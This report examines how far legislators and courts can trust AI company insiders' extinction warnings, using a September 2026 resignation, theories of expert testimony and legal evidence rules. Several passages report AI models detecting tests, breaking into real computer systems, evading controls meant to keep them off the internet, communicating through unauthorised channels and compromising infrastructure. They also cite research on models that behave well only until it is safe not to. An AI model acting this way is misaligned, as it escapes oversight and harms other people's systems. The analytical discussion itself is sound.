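# How Much Weight to Give AI Insiders' Warnings: Expertise against Self-Interest

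## Why AI insiders' warnings divide their audience

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose models of their day. For years, some of their leaders and employees have said that the technology could cause a catastrophe as large as human extinction. Others in the industry think this fear is overblown. Legislators, regulators, judges and journalists mostly cannot check either claim themselves, so they have to decide how far to believe people who know more than they do and who also gain from being believed.

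In this report, an insider is a current or recent employee, executive or founder of a company that develops frontier AI systems. Risk testimony is an insider's public claim about how dangerous AI is or will become, whether it is a warning or a reassurance. A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability, so a credence of 0.1 means the person thinks the claim has a one in ten chance of being true. An interested witness is someone who stands to gain or lose by whether others believe their testimony. The gain can be money, status or a policy the witness wants, so nearly every insider is an interested witness under this definition.

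### The week of 8 September 2026

On Tuesday 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, announced on the social network X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from an enormous body of text. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability, and "gambling with our lives". His most widely shared line, from a thread that Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger* reproduces at length, was that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ...". He added that this was not a marketing stunt, and that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but admit to fear in private.

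Evan Hubinger replied the same night that Coxon was correct. Hubinger leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team (alignment means getting an AI system's aims and conduct to match what people want), and he had not resigned. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. He considered the risk from present models low and was worried instead about recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI systems builds a more capable one. Coxon similarly said on CNN that no current model could cause extinction, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*.

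A third Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, who leads work there on overseeing AI systems, recommended Coxon's thread. Writing in a personal capacity, Marks said that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction or something similarly bad, perhaps within a few years, and that more senior employees tend to be more worried. He said they continue partly for commercial reasons and partly because they think they are racing less responsible developers. The New Republic's *Anthropic Insiders Casually Admit AI Could “Kill All Humans”* noted that he attached an open letter in which more than 1,000 research staff at frontier companies asked the US government to support tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development.

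Support also came from outside Anthropic. Constantin (2026), in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*, counted OpenAI researchers among those who backed the claim. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment at OpenAI and later led safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, wrote of a "meaningful risk" that people would lose control of AI catastrophically and irreversibly in the very near term. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about risk, told the BBC that 10% was "a not unreasonable estimate". Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) carried both remarks. Christiano was not a detached observer, since he was joining OpenAI's board and its safety committee that same week.

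People who agreed with Coxon about the danger did not agree with everything he said. Hubinger's "trying its best" is hard to reconcile with "neither company is acting responsibly", and City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* quoted an Anthropic spokesperson who claimed some of the strongest safeguards in the industry. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. His complaint was about what the pressure to race would do later.

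The bluntest dismissal came from Emil Michael, chief technology officer of the US Defense Department. At a defence conference, he described a "doom loop" in which people talk themselves into mass unemployment and the destruction of humanity, and he said that all these fears had gathered in "one well-written tweet". He thought the free market, cooperation within the industry and engagement with government could deal with the harms. Michael is not an AI insider, but he has his own interest in the matter. Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher’s AI Warning* (2026), which reports his remarks, also notes that he has driven the Pentagon's adoption of AI and helped lead its negotiations with Anthropic over limits on military use. Those talks collapsed, the department declared Anthropic a threat to the supply chain, and Anthropic sued.

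Many commentators attributed the warnings to commercial motives. Anthropic was weeks away from a share sale that could value it at $2 trillion, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported that some readers saw Hubinger's post as a communications blunder and others as deliberate fear marketing. Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology and work, called the rhetoric "deranged" and dismissed it as hype. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* questioned where the probabilities came from.

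Gary Marcus, the academic critic of the AI industry whom that article mentions, took a position in between. He thought Coxon was exaggerating what AI would do soon, but found his first-hand account of the two companies disconcerting and plausible. Three months earlier, Marcus had been much harsher about the companies' own talk of a possible slowdown, saying in The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026) that it looked like "pre-IPO marketing". The two messages were not identical, but his reactions surely differed partly because the first came in June from a company about to sell shares and the second came in September from a man who had just quit.

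Coxon's larger audience is no reason to trust Coxon more than Sharma or Leike. Coxon's posts drew over 100 million views within days, while Jan Leike's very similar resignation message from OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, attributes much of the gap to timing, since the public had meanwhile turned against data centres. He also borrows Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's concept of the availability cascade, in which a claim comes to seem more plausible simply because people keep encountering it. This can happen with a true warning as easily as with a false one.

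Darren Jones, a former British Treasury minister, wrote to the UN secretary-general and others that some people feared the end of humanity and others saw marketing hype, and "either way, governments must now step in". But the two readings call for different responses. The treaty on superintelligence that Jones wants makes sense if the warnings are roughly right, but if they are hype before a share sale, they are a matter for the regulators who protect investors.

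Regulators in particular need to know whether to believe developers' warnings, because politicians already cite developers' own risk estimates as grounds for restraining them. Fortune (2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders, promising a bill to pause AI development, said that "the very people building this technology admit" the threat. If those estimates are credible, they are a strong reason to make developers prove a system safe before they go ahead with it, but if they are sales talk, such a rule needs another justification.

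### Meaning it and being right

Much of the September quarrel was about sincerity, or whether the speakers believed what they said. Coxon's most quoted sentence reports what other people believe. Hubinger and Marks confirmed that report, and the critics who called it marketing were denying it. But evidence that a speaker is sincere is not evidence that what they say is true.

Even if Coxon has described his colleagues accurately and both companies are full of frightened people, their fear doesn't show that AI will kill anyone. That depends on how future systems behave and what people manage to do about it, and a researcher can be sincerely wrong about both. Conversely, an executive who talks up the danger only to impress investors might happen to be describing a real one.

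Sincerity still matters in a limited way, because a warning reveals what the speaker has concluded from the evidence only if the speaker is sincere. The listener still has to judge how much weight that conclusion deserves.

### Defer, discount, or judge the arguments

People who heard the September warnings tended to respond in one of three ways. Some deferred to the insiders. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) explains that these people see models the public has not seen, so it seems reckless not to take them seriously. This argument has considerable merit. Coxon described models that can detect when they are being tested as "just a daily fact" of his work. In July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests, and it disclosed a fourth in the week Coxon resigned. Outsiders depended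 on the company to search its own records and report what it found. It is often sensible to trust whoever holds most of the evidence, as patients do with their doctors.

Readers can't defer to all insiders when insiders disagree. Coxon says that neither company is acting responsibly, while Anthropic's spokesperson, who speaks for people with at least as much access as Coxon had, points to the company's safeguards. Deferring to insiders also requires a great deal of trust, since VandeHei and Allen themselves call the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise".

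Others discounted the warnings because the speakers profit. Richard Seymour argues in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that a machine powerful enough to destroy everyone is also worth a massive share of society's resources. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, likewise treats the extinction warning as an advertisement for the product's power. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, lists and rejects other versions of the argument, including the suspicions that talk of extinction distracts from present harms such as plagiarism and water use, and that companies want rules only the largest of them could meet.

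None of this requires anyone to lie. If insiders would give the same warnings whether or not the danger was real, the warnings give a listener no information about it. Their conduct adds to the doubt. In *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?*, Olson points out that Anthropic keeps building what it says it fears, arguing that stopping would hand the lead to someone less careful. She writes that, by that logic, perhaps nothing could make it stop. A listener may reasonably wonder how firmly people hold a belief that never seems to keep them from launching a product.

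The charge fits some speakers much better than others, though. Coxon left before his Anthropic shares vested. Alexander documents that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was debating the risk from superintelligence in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Anyone who discounts warnings because of the speaker's self-interest also has to discount reassurances for the same reason. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field who says he is not worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

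People who discount insiders' warnings also tend to overestimate what this achieves. Discounting a warning removes a reason to believe it, but isn't evidence against it. Someone who gives the warnings no weight should return to whatever they thought about AI before hearing them, whether or not they thought it was safe.

The remaining option is to ignore who is speaking and judge the arguments. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for this on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, under the heading *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*. They say that whether talk of danger is profitable has no bearing on whether the danger is real. In their view, executives' schemes are relevant to how far we should trust executives, but to learn whether AI is dangerous we have to ask questions such as whether anybody can build a system that stays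 friendly after it has surpassed human intelligence.

This is logically right. It is also the best of the three courses for a reader with the training and the evidence, and the other two are substitutes for it. Most legislators and judges lack the training or the evidence.

Part of the trouble is that people can follow an argument without being able to test it. The public facts about the summer's break-ins, for example, settle little. To Coxon and Hubinger, the break-ins look like early signs of something much worse. Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits told Hall, in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, that they have generally been security incidents, a kind of problem people have decades of practice in fighting. He readily granted, though, that alignment looks harder than his own work. A senator can read both accounts carefully and find both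 convincing. She would probably find a subtly flawed argument convincing too, because she lacks the skill to spot the flaw. When she sides with one of them, she is in practice deciding which expert to trust.

The other part of the explanation is that several of the premises are insiders' reports rather than arguments, so outsiders can't confirm or refute them by reasoning alone. These include Hubinger's statement that Anthropic has no plan for aligning a superintelligence, Coxon's account of what executives admit in private, and Anthropic's remark that recursive self-improvement is coming faster than it expected. An outsider can either accept these reports from the people who were there, with whatever allowance seems right, or do without them.

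Yudkowsky and Soares also end up appealing to who the speakers are. On the same page, they say they warned of the danger with "zero corporate incentives", years before the companies existed, and they point to others who share their alarm, including a Nobel prizewinner, whistleblowers from the companies and several hundred researchers. This is reasonable, but facts about who is speaking and what they stand to gain are relevant only if testimony counts as evidence.

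## Separating what insiders know from what they guess

In "Epistemic Dependence" (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig defended believing experts. Suppose Ann has good evidence for a claim, and Ben has none but has good reason to think that Ann does. Hardwig argued that Ben has good reason to believe the claim, even if he couldn't follow Ann's evidence. Scientists rely on one another in the same way. Hardwig's example was a particle physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment alone. If it were never rational to take someone's word, even those physicists wouldn't know what they had found.

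In "The Role of Trust in Knowledge" (1991), Hardwig argues that anyone who takes an expert's word relies on that expert to be honest, competent in the field, careful in the work and realistic about where their knowledge stops. AI insiders can easily fall short on the last condition. A researcher may describe what happened in last week's training run and then, in the same tone, what will happen to civilisation. A listener who rightly believes the first claim may believe the second out of habit, so it is safer to judge the two separately.

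### Four kinds of claim

Most risk testimony mixes observations, capability forecasts, catastrophe probabilities and policy recommendations. The insider's advantage over a well-informed outsider is largest for observations and shrinks with each later item on that list.

An observation is something the speaker saw inside the company, especially in systems the public can't use yet. For example, Coxon told Axios that models can tell when they are being tested. He worked with such models every day, which most of his readers have never done. He could still be lying or misreading what he saw, but outsiders usually have few similar observations to compare with his account.

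A capability forecast is a claim about what AI systems will be able to do in the next year or so. Insiders know which models are in training, how much computing power the company has set aside for the next ones and how its small trial runs have gone. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, drew on such knowledge in an essay of 6 September, writing that internal results had made him more confident that the current pace of progress could extend into recursive self-improvement, according to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*. But he was still extrapolating from those results, which outsiders can also do from the public record of past models.

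A catastrophe probability is an estimate of how likely AI is to do enormous harm. For AI to kill everyone, somebody must build a sufficiently capable system, its aims must go wrong, the safeguards must fail, and then governments, armies and everybody else must fail to stop it. Private evidence from a company bears mostly on the early steps. A researcher at Anthropic has no special knowledge of how a government would respond to an AI system that had escaped control.

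A policy recommendation depends on all of this and on values, such as how much risk is worth running for new medicines and who should decide. Insiders can often tell, for example, which rules a company could evade or whether an inspector could detect a secret training run. But their opinion on how much risk the public should accept counts for no more than anyone else's.

### Hubinger's and Coxon's statements, line by line

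The table applies this division to what Hubinger and Coxon said in September. Their words come from the thread and the interviews that International Business Times collected, from Hubinger's reply, and from Attack of the Fanboy's *Why Did Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resign?*, which gives Coxon's policy proposal in full.

| Speaker | Statement | Kind of claim | What the speaker had to go on |
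|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | People at Anthropic really believe AI could kill all humans | Observation, of colleagues | Working with them |
| Hubinger | The chance of this within a decade is above 10% | Catastrophe probability | Personal judgement |
| Hubinger | Anthropic is trying its best | Observation and a verdict on it | Working there |
| Hubinger | It has no plan for aligning a superintelligence | Observation | Leading the team that works on the problem |
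| Hubinger | It is not clearly on track to get one | Forecast of research progress | The state of that research |
| Hubinger | The risk from present models is low | Catastrophe probability, for existing systems | Tests of those systems |
| Coxon | Neither company is acting responsibly | Observation and a verdict on it | Three years across both companies |
| Coxon | AI will soon be able to hack anything and transform any field overnight | Capability forecast | Pretraining research and recent progress |
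| Coxon | The people building AI believe it could kill everyone by 2030 | Observation, of colleagues | Conversations at work |
| Coxon | Executives admit to fears in private that they play down in the press | Observation, of colleagues | Private conversations |
| Coxon | Things could be out of control by the end of next year | Capability forecast and catastrophe probability | Extrapolation |
| Coxon | Stopping a global race may require a temporary ban on improving capabilities | Policy recommendation | His own values and his reading of politics |

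Coxon's most famous line describes how likely other people think a catastrophe is. His observation that they believe this is well supported. Hubinger and Marks confirmed it at Anthropic, and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, wrote that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone. Coxon also told WIRED that he had heard the phrases "endgame" and "crunch time" at Anthropic, which colleagues can contradict more easily than a general impression. His claim that executives are more frightened in private is weaker because, as Open's *'AI could kill us all'* notes, nobody can independently verify it.

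The most informative line in Hubinger's reply is probably the one about the missing plan, since he leads the work and would know if a plan existed. Marks gave a slightly different account, writing that developers can nudge AI systems towards better behaviour but can't robustly align them. "Insofar as there is a plan", he said, it is to make AI systems good enough at alignment training that they can align their successors better than people can align today's systems. So Hubinger may have meant that Anthropic has no plan he considers adequate. A regulator who reads both statements can ask Anthropic for evidence that its current models do alignment research well and that researchers can tell when a model is deliberately doing it badly.

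Hubinger's 10% is much less useful to a regulator. It is his personal figure, not an Anthropic estimate, as Financial Express points out. He also didn't explain in detail how AI might cause extinction, according to Vesti.bg's *„Шансът ИИ да убие хората е над 10%“*, a Bulgarian news article based on the BBC's reporting. His statement that today's models pose little risk is also a probability, but it has much better support because his team can test those models.

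Coxon's verdict that neither company is acting responsibly combines what he saw with the standard he judged it by. Stanciuc (2026) separates the two in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Coxon thought the safety work at both companies was inadequate for the pressure it was under, but he didn't claim it was fake. He also thought private companies shouldn't decide alone whether to develop such systems. Two people could agree on every fact about Anthropic's safety work and still disagree about whether it was responsible to carry on.

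An insider's knowledge also depends on where and when they worked. Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months. He joined OpenAI in 2023 and worked on major projects there, including GPT-4o, according to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*. His knowledge of OpenAI is therefore deeper than his knowledge of Anthropic, but older. He had already left OpenAI by July, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. He cites that attack as a warning shot, but he had no more access to OpenAI's internal records of it than any other outsider.

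### Why the advantage shrinks

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans explain part of the pattern in *Rethinking Expertise* (2007). They distinguish contributory expertise, which is the ability to do the work of a specialism, from interactional expertise, which is the ability to talk about it fluently after long contact with the people who do that work. Both are specific to a specialism, and a scientist working far outside their own is in much the same position as a layperson. Coxon has contributory expertise in pretraining. Hubinger has it in alignment, where Coxon may well have only interactional expertise. Neither has shown contributory expertise in epidemics, war or how governments act in an emergency, though these all affect how likely extinction is.

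Collins and Evans also warn against judging expertise by titles. In "The Third Wave of Science Studies" (2002), they discuss Brian Wynne's research on sheep farmers in Cumbria, in northern England, after fallout from Chernobyl reached their hills. The farmers had no scientific credentials, but they knew things about their land and animals that the government's scientists had missed. By the same reasoning, a 27-year-old who has spent three years in pretraining is worth listening to about pretraining, and a senior title should count for little outside the work that earned it. Marks's remark that more senior employees tend to be more worried is interesting mainly because senior people see more of a company's plans, but seniority doesn't give them practice at estimating the chance of extinction.

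Nobody has had that practice, and the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein showed why this matters in "Conditions for Intuitive Expertise" (2009). Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions quickly without consciously comparing options, while Kahneman had studied confident professionals whose predictions were poor. Despite this difference, they agreed on two conditions for trusting a skilled person's intuition. The environment has to be regular enough that the cues a person notices go with particular outcomes, and the person needs long practice with prompt, clear feedback to learn which cues matter.

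Nurses who sense that a premature baby is developing an infection meet both conditions. People who pick individual shares or make long-range political forecasts generally don't, however experienced they are. Kahneman and Klein added that the same professional can have skill at some tasks and none at others, often without noticing where the skill ends. Confidence is a poor guide to whether someone has skill at a task, because people can feel equally sure either way.

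A researcher who says that a training run looks wrong is in roughly the nurse's position, since the measurements are regular and the researcher often finds out within days whether the hunch was right. Forecasting capabilities a year ahead is harder, because even a veteran of the field has had only a few rounds of feedback and the methods for building models keep changing. No one has had any feedback on which early signs precede human extinction, so even very good researchers have untrained intuitions about it.

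Kahneman and Klein wrote about intuition, but a probability can also come from explicit calculation. Nuclear engineers estimate the chance of a kind of accident that has never happened by combining the failure rates of pumps, valves and operators, for which they have records. AI researchers can measure some comparable components, such as how often a present model deceives the people testing it. But they have no failure rates for a superintelligence, because nobody has built one, and they disagree most about how to extrapolate from present models to future ones.

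Given the lack of feedback, Hubinger's figure could just as well be too low as too high. LeCun's reassurance has the same weakness, since neither he nor Hubinger has seen how superintelligence turns out.

Surveys offer a rough check on how much secret evidence contributes to such figures. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, compares Hubinger's estimate with a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts. The typical respondent put a 5% chance on AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when asked specifically about people losing control of advanced AI. Most of these researchers could not have seen what Hubinger has seen since. His figure is similar to theirs but gloomier, because he was speaking of everyone dying within a decade and the survey set no deadline.

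Hubinger didn't need secret evidence to become worried. In 2019, before Anthropic existed, he and four co-authors published *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which argued that training could produce a system with its own aims that behaved well only until it was safe to stop. Anyone could read that argument and try to refute it. What he has seen at Anthropic may have raised or lowered his estimate, but he doesn't say which in his post. An account of how much particular findings changed his estimate would be more useful to readers than the figure alone.

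### What a layperson can still check

Knowing which claims an insider is well placed to make doesn't settle whom to believe when two insiders disagree. The philosopher Alvin Goldman took up this problem in "Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?" (2001). He asked how a novice could reasonably choose between rival experts, and he found five kinds of evidence that a novice might be able to use:

- the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against each other's
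- whether other experts agree with one side or the other
- what people qualified to judge expertise think of them, including through degrees and other credentials
- the experts' interests and biases
- the experts' track records

Goldman didn't think any of these was easy to use. A novice who can't judge whether an argument's premises are true can still watch whether each expert answers the other's objections. Goldman conceded that this is only indirect evidence of who is right, because some people are better at debating. Agreement adds no further evidence if one person would repeat whatever the other said, true or false.

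In the September statements, Hubinger, Marks and Coxon each draw on their own conversations when they say that their colleagues are afraid, so the second and third reports add something to the first. If all three also gave similar odds of extinction, they might have absorbed the same few arguments in the same offices, and their three estimates would then be little better evidence than one.

Goldman thought track records can be a novice's best evidence, because a claim that only experts can assess today may become one that anyone can assess later. In his example, a novice can't check an astronomer's calculation that an eclipse will occur on a certain date, but can see whether it happens. Coxon's forecast for the end of 2027 is a little like this, although "out of control" would need a definition before anyone could judge the forecast. Hubinger's 10% chance of extinction within a decade is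 much harder to test. Survival wouldn't refute it, because he considered survival more likely, and extinction would leave nobody to check. His record on nearer and smaller questions could still help a novice assess his judgement.

### How much the companies keep to themselves

All this assumes that insiders have useful private evidence. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that AI companies "possess substantial non-public information" about what their systems can and can't do, how adequate their protective measures are, and the risk levels of different kinds of harm. They added that the companies had only weak obligations to share some of this with governments, and none to share it with civil society. They also asked companies to stop using agreements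 that forbid staff to criticise them.

The signatories were in a position to know that unpublished test results and security records existed. But their phrase about risk levels conflates a company's unpublished evidence about risk with its unpublished opinion of what that evidence means. According to the article in Vesti.bg, Anthropic's August safety report included an opinion of this sort. The company judged the risk of catastrophic harm from AI that automates research to be low, but was less confident of this than before because it saw early signs of a possible acceleration. This tells outsiders what Anthropic concluded, but they still need the measurements to judge whether the risk is low.

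In "Is AI progress slowing down?" (December 2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan, Benedikt Ströbl and Sayash Kapoor questioned whether such secrets are worth much. They accepted that insiders see unreleased models, but concluded that this put them at most a few months ahead, because several companies were close to the state of the art and some released models that anyone could download and run. A few months is a small advantage in forecasting the next three years. They also thought that people overestimate what companies know in private, especially about safety. In their view, most whistleblowers turned out to be speculating like everyone else.

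They also didn't think technical expertise was a good reason to defer to insiders. They wrote that academia has just as much of it as industry, that AI forecasts mostly just crudely extend a trend, and that business and social factors matter at least as much as technical ones. Separately, they criticized industry leaders' poor forecasting record.

The claim that insiders have a lead of a few months held up fairly well in 2025. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, so its staff had the model seven months before the public did. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and said it would not release anything that strong at mathematics for months. Google DeepMind announced the same score within days. In November, about four months after OpenAI's announcement, outsiders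 caught up when the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of a model that it said performed at gold-medal level on the same contest.

The evidence from 2026 is more mixed. Nolan reports that on 8 September, the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI told journalists that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its most capable public model. Outsiders learned of the new model within two weeks, but only OpenAI's staff could watch it develop. At the same briefing OpenAI announced a mathematical breakthrough by one of its models. In October it published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model that it had still not released, many with proofs that a computer can check. Mathematicians can assess those results without access to the model, so a company can withhold a model and still share some evidence about it. But mathematicians can learn little from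 successful proofs about how the model behaves when it fails or when it thinks nobody is watching.

Companies can also keep a model from the outsiders best equipped to test it. The Financial Times reported in September that Anthropic had withheld its newest model from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced AI. A British government spokesperson declined to comment. If the report is right, even expert government testers were relying on Anthropic's account of that model. Narayanan and his colleagues' argument works best when rivals and independent researchers soon get an equivalent model, so it is weaker when the nearest equivalents are also withheld.

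Even a released model may differ from the one that staff see. The models that attacked Hugging Face were running with reduced safeguards in an internal test, according to *Anthropic Whistleblower Breaks Down the Path to How Artificial Intelligence Could Wipe* (2026), an article on the broadcaster Megyn Kelly's website. They got around controls meant to keep them off the internet, communicated through unauthorised channels and compromised parts of OpenAI's infrastructure. An academic who pays for the public version gets it with safeguards on. Waiting a few months doesn't remove that difference unless the company gives researchers the less restricted version.

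Insiders didn't learn of that attack first, though. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible, according to the company's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI had the logs all along but hadn't yet worked out what they showed. Having access to evidence is a weaker qualification than having examined it, and an employee of a large company may not have examined the evidence about a system that another team built.

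This limits the advantage of any single insider. An Anthropic researcher has no access to the model that OpenAI began training in August, so Hubinger and Coxon could know only what OpenAI or its staff had told them about it. They are well-informed outsiders on every company's systems except their own employer's. An employee's prediction about the whole industry therefore rests partly on public information.

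Narayanan and his colleagues are right about expertise in much of the field, but probably wrong about it in Coxon's area. Universities have many people who understand how language models work, but almost none have trained one at the scale of OpenAI's or Anthropic's largest, because no university has the computing power. Contributory expertise in frontier pretraining therefore sits mostly inside companies. It is most useful for judging what the next model will be able to do, and much less useful for estimating the chance of extinction, where the Princeton argument is strongest. According to Gizmodo, Coxon acknowledged that he was not revealing secrets about what the industry's leaders believe.

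How much a few months' lead matters also depends on how far ahead the insider is looking. Four months is a ninth of the three-year forecast that Narayanan and his colleagues had in mind. Coxon told the Wall Street Journal that things could be out of control by the end of next year, about sixteen months after he spoke, and four months is a quarter of that. If companies' best internal models are also speeding up work on their successors, as Pachocki expects, what staff can see today is even more useful for predicting the near future. This is a reason to give insiders more weight on next year's capabilities than the 2024 argument allowed. It adds little weight to their predictions about the next decade, which depend mostly on systems that insiders haven't seen either.

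Legislators can demand private evidence in a way that they can't demand private judgement. Pachocki said that internal results had made him more confident in his forecast about recursive self-improvement. A committee with the power to compel documents could ask for those results and have its own specialists read them, confidentially if necessary. It could also ask Hubinger for his reasons, but there may be no document behind his 10% estimate. If he explained his reasoning, the committee would mostly be looking at an argument about systems that don't exist yet, which its own specialists could assess nearly as well as he can.

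## Whether to exclude, discount or corroborate an interested expert

Even if a committee obtains OpenAI's internal results, it will probably need OpenAI's staff to explain them, and those staff have a stake in what the committee decides. Courts have faced this problem for centuries, because the people who know most about a dispute are usually involved in it. They have tried excluding such witnesses, discounting their testimony for their interest, and requiring independent evidence to corroborate it.

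### Exclusion

Until the 1840s, English common-law courts generally refused to hear a witness who stood to gain or lose money by the verdict. The plaintiff and defendant, who often knew more about the case than anyone else, couldn't testify either. An article from Charles Dickens's magazine, on Dickens Journals Online, says that courts at home and abroad had also rejected witnesses who were related to a party or worked for one. Judges feared that such people would lie and that juries would believe them.

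The philosopher and legal reformer Jeremy Bentham attacked this rule in *Rationale of Judicial Evidence* (1827). He thought a court should exclude evidence only when the delay and expense of getting it were likely to outweigh its value. A stake in the outcome gives a witness a motive to lie, but many people with such a motive tell the truth, sometimes because it suits them. If an interested witness does lie, the judge already knows about the interest and is on guard, and questioning may expose the lie. A court that refuses to hear him permanently loses whatever truth he had to tell. Bentham also thought that affection, fear and pride could tempt a witness to lie, as money could, so a court that consistently excluded everyone with a motive would have no witnesses left.

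Parliament came to this view in stages. The Civil Procedure Act 1833 required courts to hear witnesses whose only interest was that they might later use the verdict in a case of their own, and removed that interest by barring them from using it. In 1842 Lord Denman, the Lord Chief Justice, told the House of Lords that judges since Lord Mansfield had found the exclusion of interested witnesses inconvenient. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, he said these judges thought courts should let everyone testify and leave the jury to estimate the value of the evidence.

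The Evidence Act 1843 ended the exclusion of witnesses for having an interest in the case, though the parties themselves still couldn't testify. In its preamble, Parliament complained that such exclusions often obstructed "the Inquiry after Truth" and said that the people who decide the facts should judge how far to believe a witness. According to Hansard, an MP named Escott predicted during the Commons debate that Parliament would have to admit the parties next, and it did so for civil cases in the Evidence Act 1851.

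A legislator who refuses to hear anyone with a financial stake in AI is going back to the law before 1843. She would lose Hubinger's statement that Anthropic has no plan for aligning a superintelligence, the company's evidence about its safeguards, and LeCun's reasons for not being worried. Almost everyone who has worked with an unreleased model is a current or recent employee of the company that made it, so her rule would exclude most of the evidence that outsiders can't get elsewhere.

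It is still proper to exclude interested experts from making the decision. Courts now hear interested witnesses, but they don't let anyone with money at stake in a case serve as its judge or juror. By the same reasoning, a government can listen carefully to Anthropic about what the company's models do without letting Anthropic decide how much risk the public should bear.

### Discounting

In a modern court, a witness's interest affects how much weight the jury gives the testimony. The opposing lawyer can ask an expert what the side that called her is paying her and whether she owns shares in it. The jury then decides how much to allow for that interest, without a formula.

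American federal courts add a check on experts that has little to do with money. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the side calling an expert must show that its witness probably meets four conditions:

- the expert's specialised knowledge will help the court
- the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data
- it comes from reliable principles and methods
- the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the facts of the case

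Carlton Fields' *Amendments to Federal Rule of Evidence 702 Take Effect in December 2023* explains that judges were already supposed to apply this burden of proof, but the rule's text did not state it until December 2023, when the last condition also took its present wording. According to RumbergerKirk's *No Sea Changes to See Here in 2023 Amendment to Rule 702*, the committee that drafts the rules had found that some judges were admitting experts without checking the basis of their opinions, because they thought a weak basis was always a matter for the jury. The committee also wrote that forensic experts should not claim certainty when their method is subjective, according to JD Supra, a legal news service.

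An expert needs data to satisfy Rule 702 even if they have no stake in the case, and an expert with good data can satisfy it despite a large fee. The Supreme Court had explained why in *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997). Robert Joiner, an electrician with lung cancer, blamed chemicals called PCBs in the electrical equipment he had worked on. His experts agreed, citing four studies of other workers. But the researchers behind two of the studies had been unwilling to suggest a link between PCBs and lung cancer. The third study concerned a particular mineral oil, and the workers in the fourth had been exposed to many other possible carcinogens. The Court held that a judge need not admit an opinion connected to the data "only by the ipse dixit of the expert", meaning only because the expert says so. In such a case there may be "too great an analytical gap" between the data and the opinion, a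 phrase that appears in the Environmental Law Reporter's summary of the case.

Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% has a similar gap, because his team's data come from present models and his conclusion is about much more capable ones. The same gap exists when someone infers from the good behaviour of present models that a superintelligence would be safe. Either opinion could be correct, just as Joiner's experts may have been right about his cancer, but anyone who accepts such an opinion relies on the speaker's judgement to get from the data to the conclusion.

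A legislator has no jury to protect, so she can hear the opinion anyway and try to find out how wide the gap is between it and the evidence. She could ask Hubinger which of his team's results would have changed his figure had they come out differently, and by how much. Her advisers can then examine any results he names. If he can't name any, the 10% rests mostly on his word, and she should discount it more than the rest of his testimony.

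### Corroboration

Patent law takes a stricter approach. Until 2013 the United States generally awarded a patent to the first person to invent something, even if a rival had applied sooner. An inventor could therefore win a valuable patent by persuading a court that she had the idea first, though nobody else can see when a person has an idea. In 1897 a court warned that accepting an inventor's unsupported word would "offer great temptation to perjury" and leave the other side with almost no way to rebut it. American courts have since required corroboration, which is supporting evidence that doesn't depend on the person who made the claim.

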